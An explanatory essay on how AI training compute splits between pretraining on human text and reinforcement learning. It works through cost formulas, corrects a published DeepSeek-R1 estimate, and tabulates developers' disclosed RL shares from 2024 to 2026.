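# How future AI training compute may divide between human data and learning from experience

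## What the two kinds of training are and how their compute is counted

Developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, most of it by humans. In the second, the model learns from experience. It attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In today's language models, this second stage is mainly reinforcement learning (RL). Specialized chips do the arithmetic for both stages, and the amount of arithmetic is the training compute. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Training a large model takes more than 10²⁴ FLOPs.

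Developers used to put far more compute into pretraining than into later stages. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) listed 2,664,000 chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training, the general term for all training after pretraining. Some developers now report using as much compute for RL as for pretraining, or more. How far this shift goes matters for the size of future training runs, but the evidence is mostly ratios, and people count the two halves of the ratio differently. The best-known early estimate, for DeepSeek's R1 model, was well over ten times too high.

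### Pretraining

The training data is text, such as web pages, books, code and academic papers. Software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a sequence of tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. The text already contains the true next token, so scoring is automatic. If the model gave that token a probability *p*, its loss on the token is −log *p*, which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows without limit as *p* falls toward zero.

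The training program then works backward through the network to find which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, and moves each one slightly in that direction. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model. It can continue almost any text plausibly and has picked up a great deal of knowledge, but it has not yet been trained to answer questions or complete tasks.

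Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives an unusually clean example. The company pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated material, used no text from language models, and tried to filter out any in its sources. It then trained on 3.55 trillion tokens in "mid-training", a stage many developers use to shift the mix toward science, mathematics and code.

### Reinforcement learning

RL needs tasks and a way to score attempts at them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail how DeepSeek used RL to build a reasoning model from V3's base model. An early version, R1-Zero, learned by RL alone, so its training is easy to follow.

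At each update the program takes 32 questions, for instance competition mathematics problems with known answers. For each question the model writes 16 complete responses, reasoning included. Every response is a rollout. The model generates it one token at a time, with some randomness, so the 16 differ. A program then checks the final answer against the known one or, for code, runs the result on test cases. This is a verifiable reward: no person or model has to judge the work. (R1-Zero also earned reward for putting its reasoning in the required format.)

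The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), next compares each rollout with the others on the same question. If rollout *i* earned reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program adjusts the parameters to make every token in the right responses more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. It limits how much a single update can change the model and penalizes drift away from a reference copy. Then it draws new questions for the updated model to answer. During 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from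 15.6% to 77.9%.

When the attempts in a group are all right or all wrong, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them, but generating them still uses compute. Microsoft AI therefore tries each task 16 times first and drops it if the pass rate falls outside a chosen range. Only the remaining tasks get a further 128 attempts.

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers score the responses with a reward model, trained to imitate preferences between responses, or ask a language model to grade them. In other tasks, the model can use tools. In a software task, for example, it may read files, edit them and run tests over hundreds of turns before the result is scored. An RL environment consists of the task, the setting in which the model acts and the check at the end.

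The two main parts of post-training are RL and supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning uses next-token prediction, as pretraining does, but on a small set of chosen example responses.

### The cost formulas

Passing one token through the network takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find the adjustments takes about 4 more. Pretraining does both for every token, so

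pretraining compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, which use the total to determine whether a model falls under stricter rules. For a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only part of its network for any one token, only the active parameters count. The formula leaves out the compute for attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones. This compute grows with the length of the text and is no longer negligible for long rollouts.

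In RL the model first has to generate each token, at 2 FLOP per parameter, and then learn from it, at the usual 6:

RL compute ≈ parameters × (2 × tokens generated + 6 × tokens learned from).

When training uses every rollout, the total is 8 FLOP per parameter per token. Discarded rollouts take only the 2 FLOP needed to generate them. DeepSeek also runs each rollout through the reference copy, which adds about 2. For general questions, it adds about 2 more by running the rollout through a reward model with the same architecture as R1, bringing the total to near 12. Some older algorithms add compute by training a second network of similar size alongside the first. A grader that writes out long reasoning can use more compute than the attempt it grades. So 8 is a rough figure for the simple case and may be far off for a modern production run.

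People use two numbers to compare RL compute with pretraining compute. The RL-to-pretraining ratio, *r*, is RL compute divided by pretraining compute. The RL share is RL compute divided by the sum of the two, or *r* / (1 + *r*). A ratio of 20% is a share of 17%, a ratio of 1 is a share of 50%, and a ratio of 9 is a share of 90%. The ratio and the share are nearly equal when RL compute is relatively small, but they diverge as it grows. If pretraining compute is fixed, increasing RL compute ninefold from a ratio of 1 raises the share only from 50% to 90%.

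### DeepSeek-R1 as a worked example

V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which most people round to 3 × 10²⁴. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately calculates 2.9 × 10²⁴, so the pretraining half of the ratio is reliable.

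The RL figure was a guess at first. The original R1 paper did not give the number of rollouts per update, so Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, written shortly after R1's release in January 2025, borrowed 1,024 questions with 64 responses each from DeepSeek's earlier work. With about 8,000 updates and 4,000 tokens per response, the total is 2.1 trillion tokens and, at 8 FLOP per parameter per token, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. (Epoch reaches 8 differently from the sum above. It counts 4 for generation instead of 2, because V3's attention requires so much arithmetic, and adds 4 for the backward pass without a second forward pass.) The ratio is then near 20% and the RL share near 17%. A later Epoch AI article used the 20% as a starting point for guessing how much RL compute had gone into OpenAI's o1.

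Epoch correctly called the batch size the biggest source of uncertainty in its calculation. DeepSeek's revised paper reports that each update used 32 questions with 16 responses each, or 512 rollouts, whereas Epoch had assumed 65,536. The table shows the revised calculation for R1-Zero, which still assumes 4,000 tokens per response, as Epoch did.

| | Epoch AI's estimate | With the numbers in *DeepSeek-R1* |
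|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per update | 65,536 | 512 |
| Updates | about 8,000 | 10,400 |
| RL tokens | 2.1 trillion | 21 billion |
| RL compute at 8 FLOP | 6 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²¹ |
| RL-to-pretraining ratio | about 20% | about 0.2% |

Longer responses would raise the right-hand column, but not by enough to reach Epoch's old figure. DeepSeek capped responses at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates and at 65,536 after that. If every rollout had reached the cap, the total would be 211 billion tokens, a tenth of Epoch's count. Epoch's compute estimate is also more than the chips could have delivered. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which could provide at most 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP at Epoch's figure for the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

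Epoch's method is sound, but its 20% figure for R1 is wrong. The figure is far too high as a measurement of the field in January 2025, and any estimate that used it as a baseline has the same error. It is still useful as an illustration of how much compute 2 trillion RL tokens would take on a model of this size.

### Why chip-hours and money give different shares

DeepSeek reports that R1's training took 147,000 chip-hours: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for producing fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself. That total is 5.5% of the 2,664,000 chip-hours used to pretrain V3. R1-Zero alone is 3.8%, about twenty times its ratio to V3's pretraining in FLOP. If responses averaged 12,000 tokens instead of 4,000, the chip-hour ratio would still be six or seven times the FLOP ratio.

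The reason is that RL uses chips less fully. During pretraining the whole text is known in advance, so a chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel. During generation each token depends on the one before, and much of the chip's time goes on fetching parameters and stored context from memory. Rollouts also differ in length, which can leave chips idle while the longest ones finish. The measure of all this is utilization, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic, and it enters the conversion directly:

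chip-hours = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600).

Multiplying chip-hours by the hourly price gives the cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% utilization for pretraining and 5–20% for RL, though its appendix lists 1–10% for RL. At 4,000 tokens per response, R1-Zero's chips ran at about 2% of their 16-bit peak, which fits the appendix's range better.

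Suppose pretraining runs at 25% utilization and RL at 10%. If RL uses 20% as much FLOP as pretraining, it uses 50% as many chip-hours. If RL runs at 5% utilization instead, the chip-hours are equal, and a developer could truthfully report spending as much on RL as on pretraining, even though RL did a fifth of the arithmetic. FLOP counts also depend on number format. The European Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision, so a stage that runs in faster 8-bit arithmetic shows more FLOP per hour on the same chip.

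The split inside an RL run is just as uneven. In its largest RL job, Microsoft AI used 4,096 of 4,864 chips (84%) to generate rollouts. Under the simple formula, generation accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP. If training used every rollout, each learning chip would have performed 16 times as many operations as each generating chip. Discarded rollouts narrow that gap somewhat, since they add operations for generation but none for learning.

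Some of the time and resources that training uses hardly appear in a FLOP count. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, shows a Microsoft AI chart of one million rollouts from one day of production. The median mathematics or science rollout took 7 minutes and one turn, while the median software engineering rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns. The model spends part of such a software engineering rollout waiting for a program to run. Lambert also lists model graders, the memory that long rollouts occupy, and the monitoring of models' reasoning, whose overhead OpenAI put at about 20% of the compute being monitored.

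Developers also use compute on training runs that they never release. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the open model of that name, explains that its developers ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings, because the theory of RL is less developed, and that testing the intermediate versions took a larger share of compute than in pretraining. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. A company-wide breakdown of compute therefore measures something different from the RL share of a single model's training compute. Lambert shows one such breakdown, estimated by analysts at SemiAnalysis, in which post-training and RL take up most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute. The estimate covers all uses of the companies' chips, including serving customers.

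### Cases that blur the line

In practice, the output of one stage often becomes the input of another, but the formulas assume that human text goes into one stage and experience into the other.

Synthetic text is the most important case. Once a checker has confirmed that a reasoning model solved a problem, developers can train the next model on the written solution. Epoch AI pointed out that this works for non-reasoning models too, and suspected that xAI had done it with Grok-3. If such text goes into pretraining, the new model's training uses 6 FLOP per parameter on each token, and this compute is counted as pretraining even though the knowledge came from trial and error. Model-written text can also enter pretraining by accident. DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* that it added no synthetic data to V3's pretraining, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by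 OpenAI's models.

Before the EU set rules for counting training compute, the only openly available ones came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025). Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer must count the compute used to generate any synthetic data it keeps private, including samples it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. It need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, to train reward models, or to train a "parent" model whose outputs it distills into a new one. These rules determine the total but don't specify which stage of training the compute belongs to.

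The exemption for parent models matters most when a developer fine-tunes on another model's reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that the RL stage of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01% as much compute as its pretraining. The model still scored well on benchmarks, but it had first trained on reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. The result therefore depended on far more RL than the ratio suggests, but OpenAI had supplied the compute for it. The same thing can happen within one company. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI used RL to train three specialist models, one in science and mathematics, one in coding with tools, and one in helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on their outputs and finished with a light round of RL. Counting only the final model's own RL would miss nearly all the learning from experience, and the Commission's exemption, read literally, permits this.

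Continued pretraining and base models borrowed from other developers complicate the compute count in a different way. Composer 2, a programming model from the coding-tool company Cursor, involves both. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes more next-token training on a code-heavy mix, followed by large-scale RL. Training started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI (Rush, *A technical report on Composer 2*). Moonshot credited Cursor with "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training" in a congratulatory message reproduced by Willison (2026). A Cursor vice president said the Kimi base accounted for roughly a quarter of the final model's compute, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

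That puts the RL share at no more than 75%, because the other three quarters include the continued pretraining, which belongs with pretraining if one goes by method. Leaving out Moonshot's work because Cursor didn't do it would raise the share. The European Commission includes such inherited compute in the total. It belongs there when measuring what went into the model, but not when measuring how a company chooses to spend its own budget.

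A developer can also build several models from the same base model. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) claims that OpenAI used one base, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. Suppose that pretraining a base takes 100 units of compute and that three models each start directly from it, with RL runs of 20, 50 and 100 units. No model has a ratio of RL to pretraining compute above 1, but across the three models the developer uses 170 units on RL and 100 on pretraining. Denain and Wu count a base only once when both it and a fine-tuned version are released. This is right for measuring a company's total spending, but it makes the result depend on how many models share a base.

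Learning during deployment fits the formulas least well. If a model kept updating its parameters from its work for real users, serving those users would already have generated the rollouts, so only the learning step, 6 of the 8 FLOP, would add compute. The other 2 could be counted as either training or service. The EU's AI Act defines cumulative training compute by activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment", which implies that training ends before use begins. If a model never stopped learning, its RL share would keep rising for as long as people used it.

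## What developers have disclosed about the split

Only about a dozen public figures exist for RL compute, ranging from well under 1% of pretraining compute in early 2025 to perhaps five times pretraining compute for a coding model released in May 2026. Several are outside estimates, and few have a clear unit. The two highest come from one company, Cursor, which started from a base model that another developer had pretrained. Most of the leading general-purpose models seem to have no public figure.

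### RL was small in early 2025

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until about September 2024, when developers found ways to train models to reason at length. For DeepSeek-V3, post-training took even less, about 0.2% of the chip-hours used for pretraining. As an illustration, Epoch AI puts the cost of GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, at around $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training.

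OpenAI gave the first sign of rapid growth in RL compute. In the livestream that introduced o3 in April 2025, it showed a chart of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against training compute. The finished o3 had 10 times the compute of o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis counted, but Epoch AI makes a good case that it was RL alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25%. If the axis showed total compute, that version could hardly have done competition mathematics, and OpenAI would have had to train a series of o1s with most of their pretraining missing.

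o3's RL compute can't be worked out from the tenfold increase alone, because o1's is not public. If the two models share a base model and o1's RL compute was 20% of its pretraining compute, the figure Epoch AI had mistakenly calculated for R1, then o3's was 200%. If o1's was 0.2%, as for R1-Zero, then o3's was 2%.

Epoch AI tried to narrow the range by looking at other reasoning models. It concluded that o1, and most likely o3, used less compute for RL than the largest training runs used in total (over 10²⁶ FLOP). But it thought the gap was probably not many orders of magnitude, because R1 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra had each used more than 10²³ FLOP for RL. R1 is no longer evidence for this, since the corrected figure for R1-Zero is about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

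Llama-Nemotron Ultra supports it only weakly. Nvidia developed the model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and reported 140,000 hours on H100 chips for the RL stage. Epoch AI assumes 30% utilization:

140,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is about 0.4% of the original model's training compute. But 30% is typical for pretraining. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% for RL, which would put the same hours at between 2.5 × 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. The true number could be somewhat higher because Nvidia generated the rollouts in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's peak speed. The ratio stays below 1% under all of these assumptions.

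For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI could estimate compute from the number of attempts instead of hours. Microsoft ran 90 updates, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, a length Epoch AI read off the middle of a graph, the model generated about 460 million tokens. The model has 14 billion parameters, so the total is 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 5 × 10¹⁹ at 8, which includes generation. Either way, the ratio is below 0.01%.

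Phi-4-reasoning was first trained on o3-mini's reasoning, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra on R1's. Both are therefore poor evidence about OpenAI's split, because OpenAI had no stronger reasoning model to copy from.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a January 2025 essay that spending on the RL stage was "small for all players" and that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. He added that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. Epoch AI, which quotes the essay, was unsure whether either sum described a real model and noted that Amodei was presumably guessing about other companies. Five months later, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025), an outside analysis, still described the labs' RL spending as generally small, especially next to pretraining.

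### Grok 4 and the claim of parity

The next month xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became the first developer to suggest that it used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Its launch announcement, *Grok 4* (July 9, 2025), describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips, with over ten times the compute of any earlier run. A chart shown at the launch also suggested that the two were equal. The next day TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025) reported that xAI had spent equally on pretraining and RL, and called this a first for the industry.

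"Pretraining scale" could mean the same number of chips, the same number of chip-hours, the same cost or the same FLOP. If it means chip-hours, and pretraining ran at 25% utilization and RL at 10%, then RL used 40% as many FLOP as pretraining, and its share of the combined total is 29% instead of 50%. xAI also said new infrastructure and algorithms made its training six times as compute-efficient, but didn't explain how it measured this. The announcement's chart of performance during training doesn't help, because its horizontal axis is labeled "Compute" but has no numbers.

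Accounts of the launch also differ on what grew tenfold. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI used 10 times as much RL compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that training as a whole took over ten times the processing power. R&D World quotes Musk as saying that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2", after one tenfold increase to Grok 3 and another to Grok 4.

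These claims can't all be true together. Let *P* and *R* be Grok 3's pretraining and RL compute. If Grok 4 used 10*R* for RL and the same again for pretraining, its total was 20*R*. If that total was also ten times Grok 3's, then

20*R* = 10(*P* + *R*), so *R* = *P*.

If pretraining and RL compute had both grown tenfold from Grok 3 to Grok 4, Grok 3 would already have been at parity, and Grok 4 would not have been the first to reach it. The simplest explanation is that only RL compute grew tenfold. If pretraining compute stayed the same, Grok 3 used about 10% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and Grok 4 took only about 1.8 times as much total training compute as Grok 3.

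Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, or about 51 days on 200,000 chips. It started from what it knew about Grok 3 and added assumptions about the scale-up. Those assumptions rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI calls "often vague", so the estimate is not independent support for parity. R&D World reports that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, claimed the company was using 10 times more compute for RL than any rival, though he had almost no published figures to compare with.

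### GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2

GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and its split is known only from outside estimates. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI's separate estimate of GPT-5's compute assumes an RL-to-pretraining ratio from 10% to 200%, which is an RL share of 9% to 67%. This range is an assumption rather than evidence of what OpenAI did, but its width shows how little an informed outsider could rule out. At the top of the range, GPT-5's total would be three times its pretraining compute, so its pretraining would have to use less than a third of GPT-4.5's total compute for GPT-5 to use less overall.

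Epoch AI also says OpenAI might not have done more RL because that would have required experiments and training data it didn't have, and competitors, especially Anthropic in coding, left it little time to get them. Kourabi and Patel add that OpenAI had problems with pretraining, since fixed, and that RL and other post-training drove the gains in its models for 18 months. If both accounts are right, GPT-5's split reflected what OpenAI could manage at the time, and may have been far from the split it would have chosen with working pretraining and plenty of RL environments.

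The most useful disclosure by a general-purpose model developer in 2025 came from DeepSeek in December, though it gives only a lower bound. In the introduction to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company puts its post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, but later in the paper it gives that figure for its "RL training budget". These are different quantities, although both statements are true if RL alone exceeds 10%.

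The 10% is probably relative to V3's original pretraining, because V3.2 descends from V3 and DeepSeek gave it next-token training on only about 946 billion more tokens. In that case, 10% is 266,000 chip-hours, less than twice the 147,000 that R1 took. This would cost about half a million dollars at $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek uses elsewhere in the paper. At the utilization rates assumed for Grok 4 above, 10% of the cost is only 4% of the FLOP.

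DeepSeek doesn't list what the budget covers. It used RL to train separate specialist models for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and three kinds of work with tools, fine-tuned one model on their outputs, and then ran thousands more RL updates on that model. It also selected some of its tasks by having a model try each one up to 100 times and dropping those the model never solved. A budget that covers training the specialists and selecting tasks could be much larger than one for the final run alone.

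### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor has disclosed more about the split than any of the larger companies. In *Introducing Composer 1.5*, published before Composer 2 came out in March 2026, the company wrote that it had scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1 on the same pretrained model. It also wrote that post-training had used more compute than pretraining the base model.

If nearly all of this post-training was RL, the RL share was above 50%, and Composer 1's ratio must have been above about 5%. The ratio can't be converted into an amount of compute because Cursor did not name the base model or give its size, and it takes far less RL to exceed the pretraining compute of a small model than that of a large one.

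Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's compute. Composer 2.5 launched on May 18, 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026). Cursor reports on its *Composer* page that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into "additional training and RL" and the rest into Kimi K2 and K2.5. Cursor therefore added about 3 times the base model's compute for Composer 2 and about 5.7 times for Composer 2.5.

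Moonshot reports in *Kimi K2* (2025) that it pretrained K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula that is 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to DeepSeek-V3. If this is at most 15% of Composer 2.5's total, the total is at least 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Cursor's part is at least 1.7 × 10²⁵. (The calculation assumes that Cursor counts in FLOP. Whatever Moonshot added between K2 and K2.5 would raise both numbers.)

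The 85% is a ceiling on the RL share, because it includes continued pretraining. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes this as further pretraining on a large code dataset, and lists the data among the details Cursor has not disclosed. For RL to fall below half of the total, continued pretraining would have to take more than 35 of every 100 units of compute, compared with 15 for Kimi K2 and K2.5. That would require at least 36 trillion tokens, more than twice what Moonshot used for K2. It seems unlikely that Cursor trained on that much code, so RL probably took up more than half of Composer 2.5's compute. If RL took up exactly half of Cursor's 85%, the run was about 1,400 times the size of R1-Zero's.

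Cursor's published account of the training is consistent with a large RL run. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes rollouts that can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, and 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests are used to score the result. Cursor created harder tasks during the run because the model had begun to solve most of the training problems.

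### General-purpose models in 2026

Developers of general-purpose models in 2026 have disclosed plenty of detail about RL but little about its share of compute. Moonshot's abstract for *Kimi K3* (2026), a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, emphasizes RL on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort, but does not give RL's share of compute. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, in which genaiassembling summarizes the 47-page report, doesn't give it either, though it mentions nine specialist models trained by RL and 51.2 million sandboxes, the isolated virtual machines in which a model can run code and use tools.

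The number of sandboxes is not enough to estimate how much compute Moonshot used for RL. If each sandbox hosted one rollout and Moonshot trained on all of them, RL would have taken 4 × 10²³ FLOP at 10,000 tokens per rollout, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 200,000 tokens. The count also includes sandboxes used to test the model rather than train it.

According to genaiassembling's summary of Moonshot's strategy, the company argues that open-model developers have moved quickly on RL and inference-time compute but have barely scaled up pretraining. It expects the gap to the best closed models to widen unless pretraining catches up. So at least one leading developer concluded in 2026 that its field had neglected pretraining, even as Cursor was reporting the highest RL shares so far.

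Other companies now add RL to models that have already had a lot of it. In September 2026 the coding company Cognition released SWE-2, which it trained from Moonshot's Kimi K3. K3 had "already undergone extensive RL for agentic coding", according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), but further RL still added 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks. Calculating SWE-2's RL share would require both Moonshot's and Cognition's RL compute, and neither figure seems to be public. The same gap affects Composer on a smaller scale, since Cursor's chart shows the compute of Kimi K2 and K2.5 without separating out any RL that Moonshot had done.

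Developers also appear to have published no split for DeepSeek V4, Meta's Muse Spark, Google's Gemini 4, OpenAI's GPT-6, the Grok models after Grok 4, or any of Anthropic's Claude models, though a figure may exist in a long technical document that few people have quoted. What developers do disclose is often of little use for estimating the split. Musk, for example, announced that a Grok base model called V9-Medium had finished training and that RL would begin within days, but gave no compute figure for either stage.

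### The figures side by side

The table converts each figure to a ratio and a share. Where a developer gave no unit, the numbers follow its own wording.

| Model | Origin of the figure | RL-to-pretraining ratio | RL share | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | DeepSeek, chip-hours | 0.2% | 0.2% | All post-training |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | DeepSeek, chip-hours | 5.5% | 5.2% | About 0.2% in FLOP for R1-Zero |
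| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Epoch AI, dollars | about 1% | about 1% | Illustration; all post-training |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, 2025 | Epoch AI, from Nvidia's chip-hours | under 1% | under 1% | First copied R1's reasoning |
| Phi-4-reasoning, 2025 | Epoch AI, from Microsoft's settings | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | First copied o3-mini's reasoning |
| o3, April 2025 | OpenAI, chart | unknown | unknown | 10 times o1's RL compute, probably |
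| Grok 4, July 2025 | xAI, no unit | about 100% | about 50% | "Pretraining scale" is undefined |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Epoch AI, assumption | 10–200% | 9–67% | Not a disclosure |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | *DeepSeek-V3.2*, cost | above 10% | above 9% | Lower bound; scope unclear |
| Composer 1.5, by March 2026 | Cursor, "compute" | above 100% | above 50% | All post-training; base unnamed |
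| Composer 2, March 2026 | Cursor vice president, "compute" | at most about 300% | at most about 75% | Includes continued pretraining |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | Cursor, "compute" | at most about 570% | at most 85% | Includes continued pretraining |

### How far the figures can be trusted

The figures rise down the table partly because the sources changed. The low figures from early 2025 come mostly from technical reports detailed enough for outsiders to calculate the shares. Nearly all of the high ones come from product announcements, in which a large amount of RL was a selling point. xAI was presenting RL as the reason for Grok 4's scores. Cursor's vice president gave the one-quarter figure for Composer 2 after users had discovered that the model was built on Kimi, so the company had reason to stress how much of the work was its own. These motives don't make the numbers false, but a developer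 that used little RL in 2026 would have had no reason to advertise it, so the models missing from the table could well have lower shares than the ones in it.

Cursor also differs from a company that does its own pretraining, because it started from a finished base model and could use nearly all of its training compute on later stages. The 85% therefore depends heavily on how much compute Cursor used relative to the amount used to train Kimi K2.5. If Cursor had used twice as much compute on the same base, its share would have risen to 92%, even if it had learned nothing new about the value of RL.

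The best split also depends on how specialized the model is. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explain that a model's parameters have finite capacity, and that Composer devotes all of it to software engineering. Code suits RL unusually well because tests can score it automatically. A general-purpose model also has to cover medicine, law and history, where automatic checks are scarcer and pretraining supplies much of the knowledge. I expect its best split to include less RL than Composer's, though no developer has disclosed a test of this.

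Alongside Composer 2.5, Cursor announced that it is training a "significantly larger model from scratch" with SpaceXAI, using 10 times more total compute. That requires new pretraining, probably a lot of it. Cursor hasn't published the planned split, but RL's share of compute could easily fall below Composer 2.5's level even if RL compute grows severalfold.

The unit is unclear even for the best figures. Cursor's 85% is a share of "compute", which most naturally means FLOP, but xAI and many others also use the word loosely. If the 85% were a share of chip-hours, and utilization were 25% for pretraining and 10% for everything Cursor added, Cursor's additions would account for 69% of the FLOP.

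Reported growth within one company is easier to trust, because the company presumably counts compute the same way for both models, so most of these problems affect the comparison less. Three companies have reported increases in RL compute between models: tenfold from o1 to o3, tenfold from Grok 3 to Grok 4, and twentyfold from Composer 1 to Composer 1.5. Despite the doubts about OpenAI's axis and xAI's wording, these reports are better evidence that RL compute grew quickly than any of the ratios are of how large it is now.

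## Theoretical arguments for and against shifting compute to experience

Some developers have moved a lot of compute into RL, but their disclosures don't show whether the shift should continue. One theoretical reason to expect it to continue is that the strongest models may have little left to learn from human data, in which case they would have to learn mostly from experience. A reason for doubt is that RL yields very little information per FLOP, and even less as tasks get longer.

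### The case for experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on RL, argued for the shift in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They write that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. They also argue that imitating people can make a model competent at many things, but human data doesn't contain theorems that nobody has found yet. To go further, they say, a model needs data that improves as the model does. Its own experience improves in this way because a stronger model attempts harder things and observes the results, while any fixed method of generating synthetic data would fall behind.

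Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then used RL to generate 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton propose going well beyond RL on problems with answer keys. Their agents would learn over months or years from one continuous stream of actions and observations, with rewards "grounded" in real outcomes, such as exam results for a tutor, resting heart rate for a health assistant, or measured strength for a designer of materials. They object to human ratings because an expert who judges a plan before anyone tries it can't reward a good idea the expert underrates. People would still choose which signals count, so a little human feedback could steer a lot of independent learning.

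The essay charts how much of the field's effort and computation goes to RL over time, but it labels the chart a sketch and doesn't calculate a compute split. The link to compute is indirect. If the supply of human text is fixed, extra pretraining compute can only make the model larger or repeat the text, while RL generates new data as long as there are useful tasks. RL's share should then rise as training budgets grow.

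Both premises are weaker than the essay suggests. It says progress from human data is "demonstrably slowing" but cites no measurements, and how much usable text remains is a separate empirical question. At least one lab, Moonshot, still wanted more pretraining in 2026.

The ceiling isn't strict either. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can learn more structure from data than went into the program that produced it. Its example is the Game of Life, in which simple rules update a grid of cells. A learner without enough compute to simulate every step does better by learning about the moving shapes that emerge, which aren't described in the rules. A language model might likewise find patterns in human writing that no human had noticed. But it can't test whether a new idea works using text alone, and I think this is the better argument for experience.

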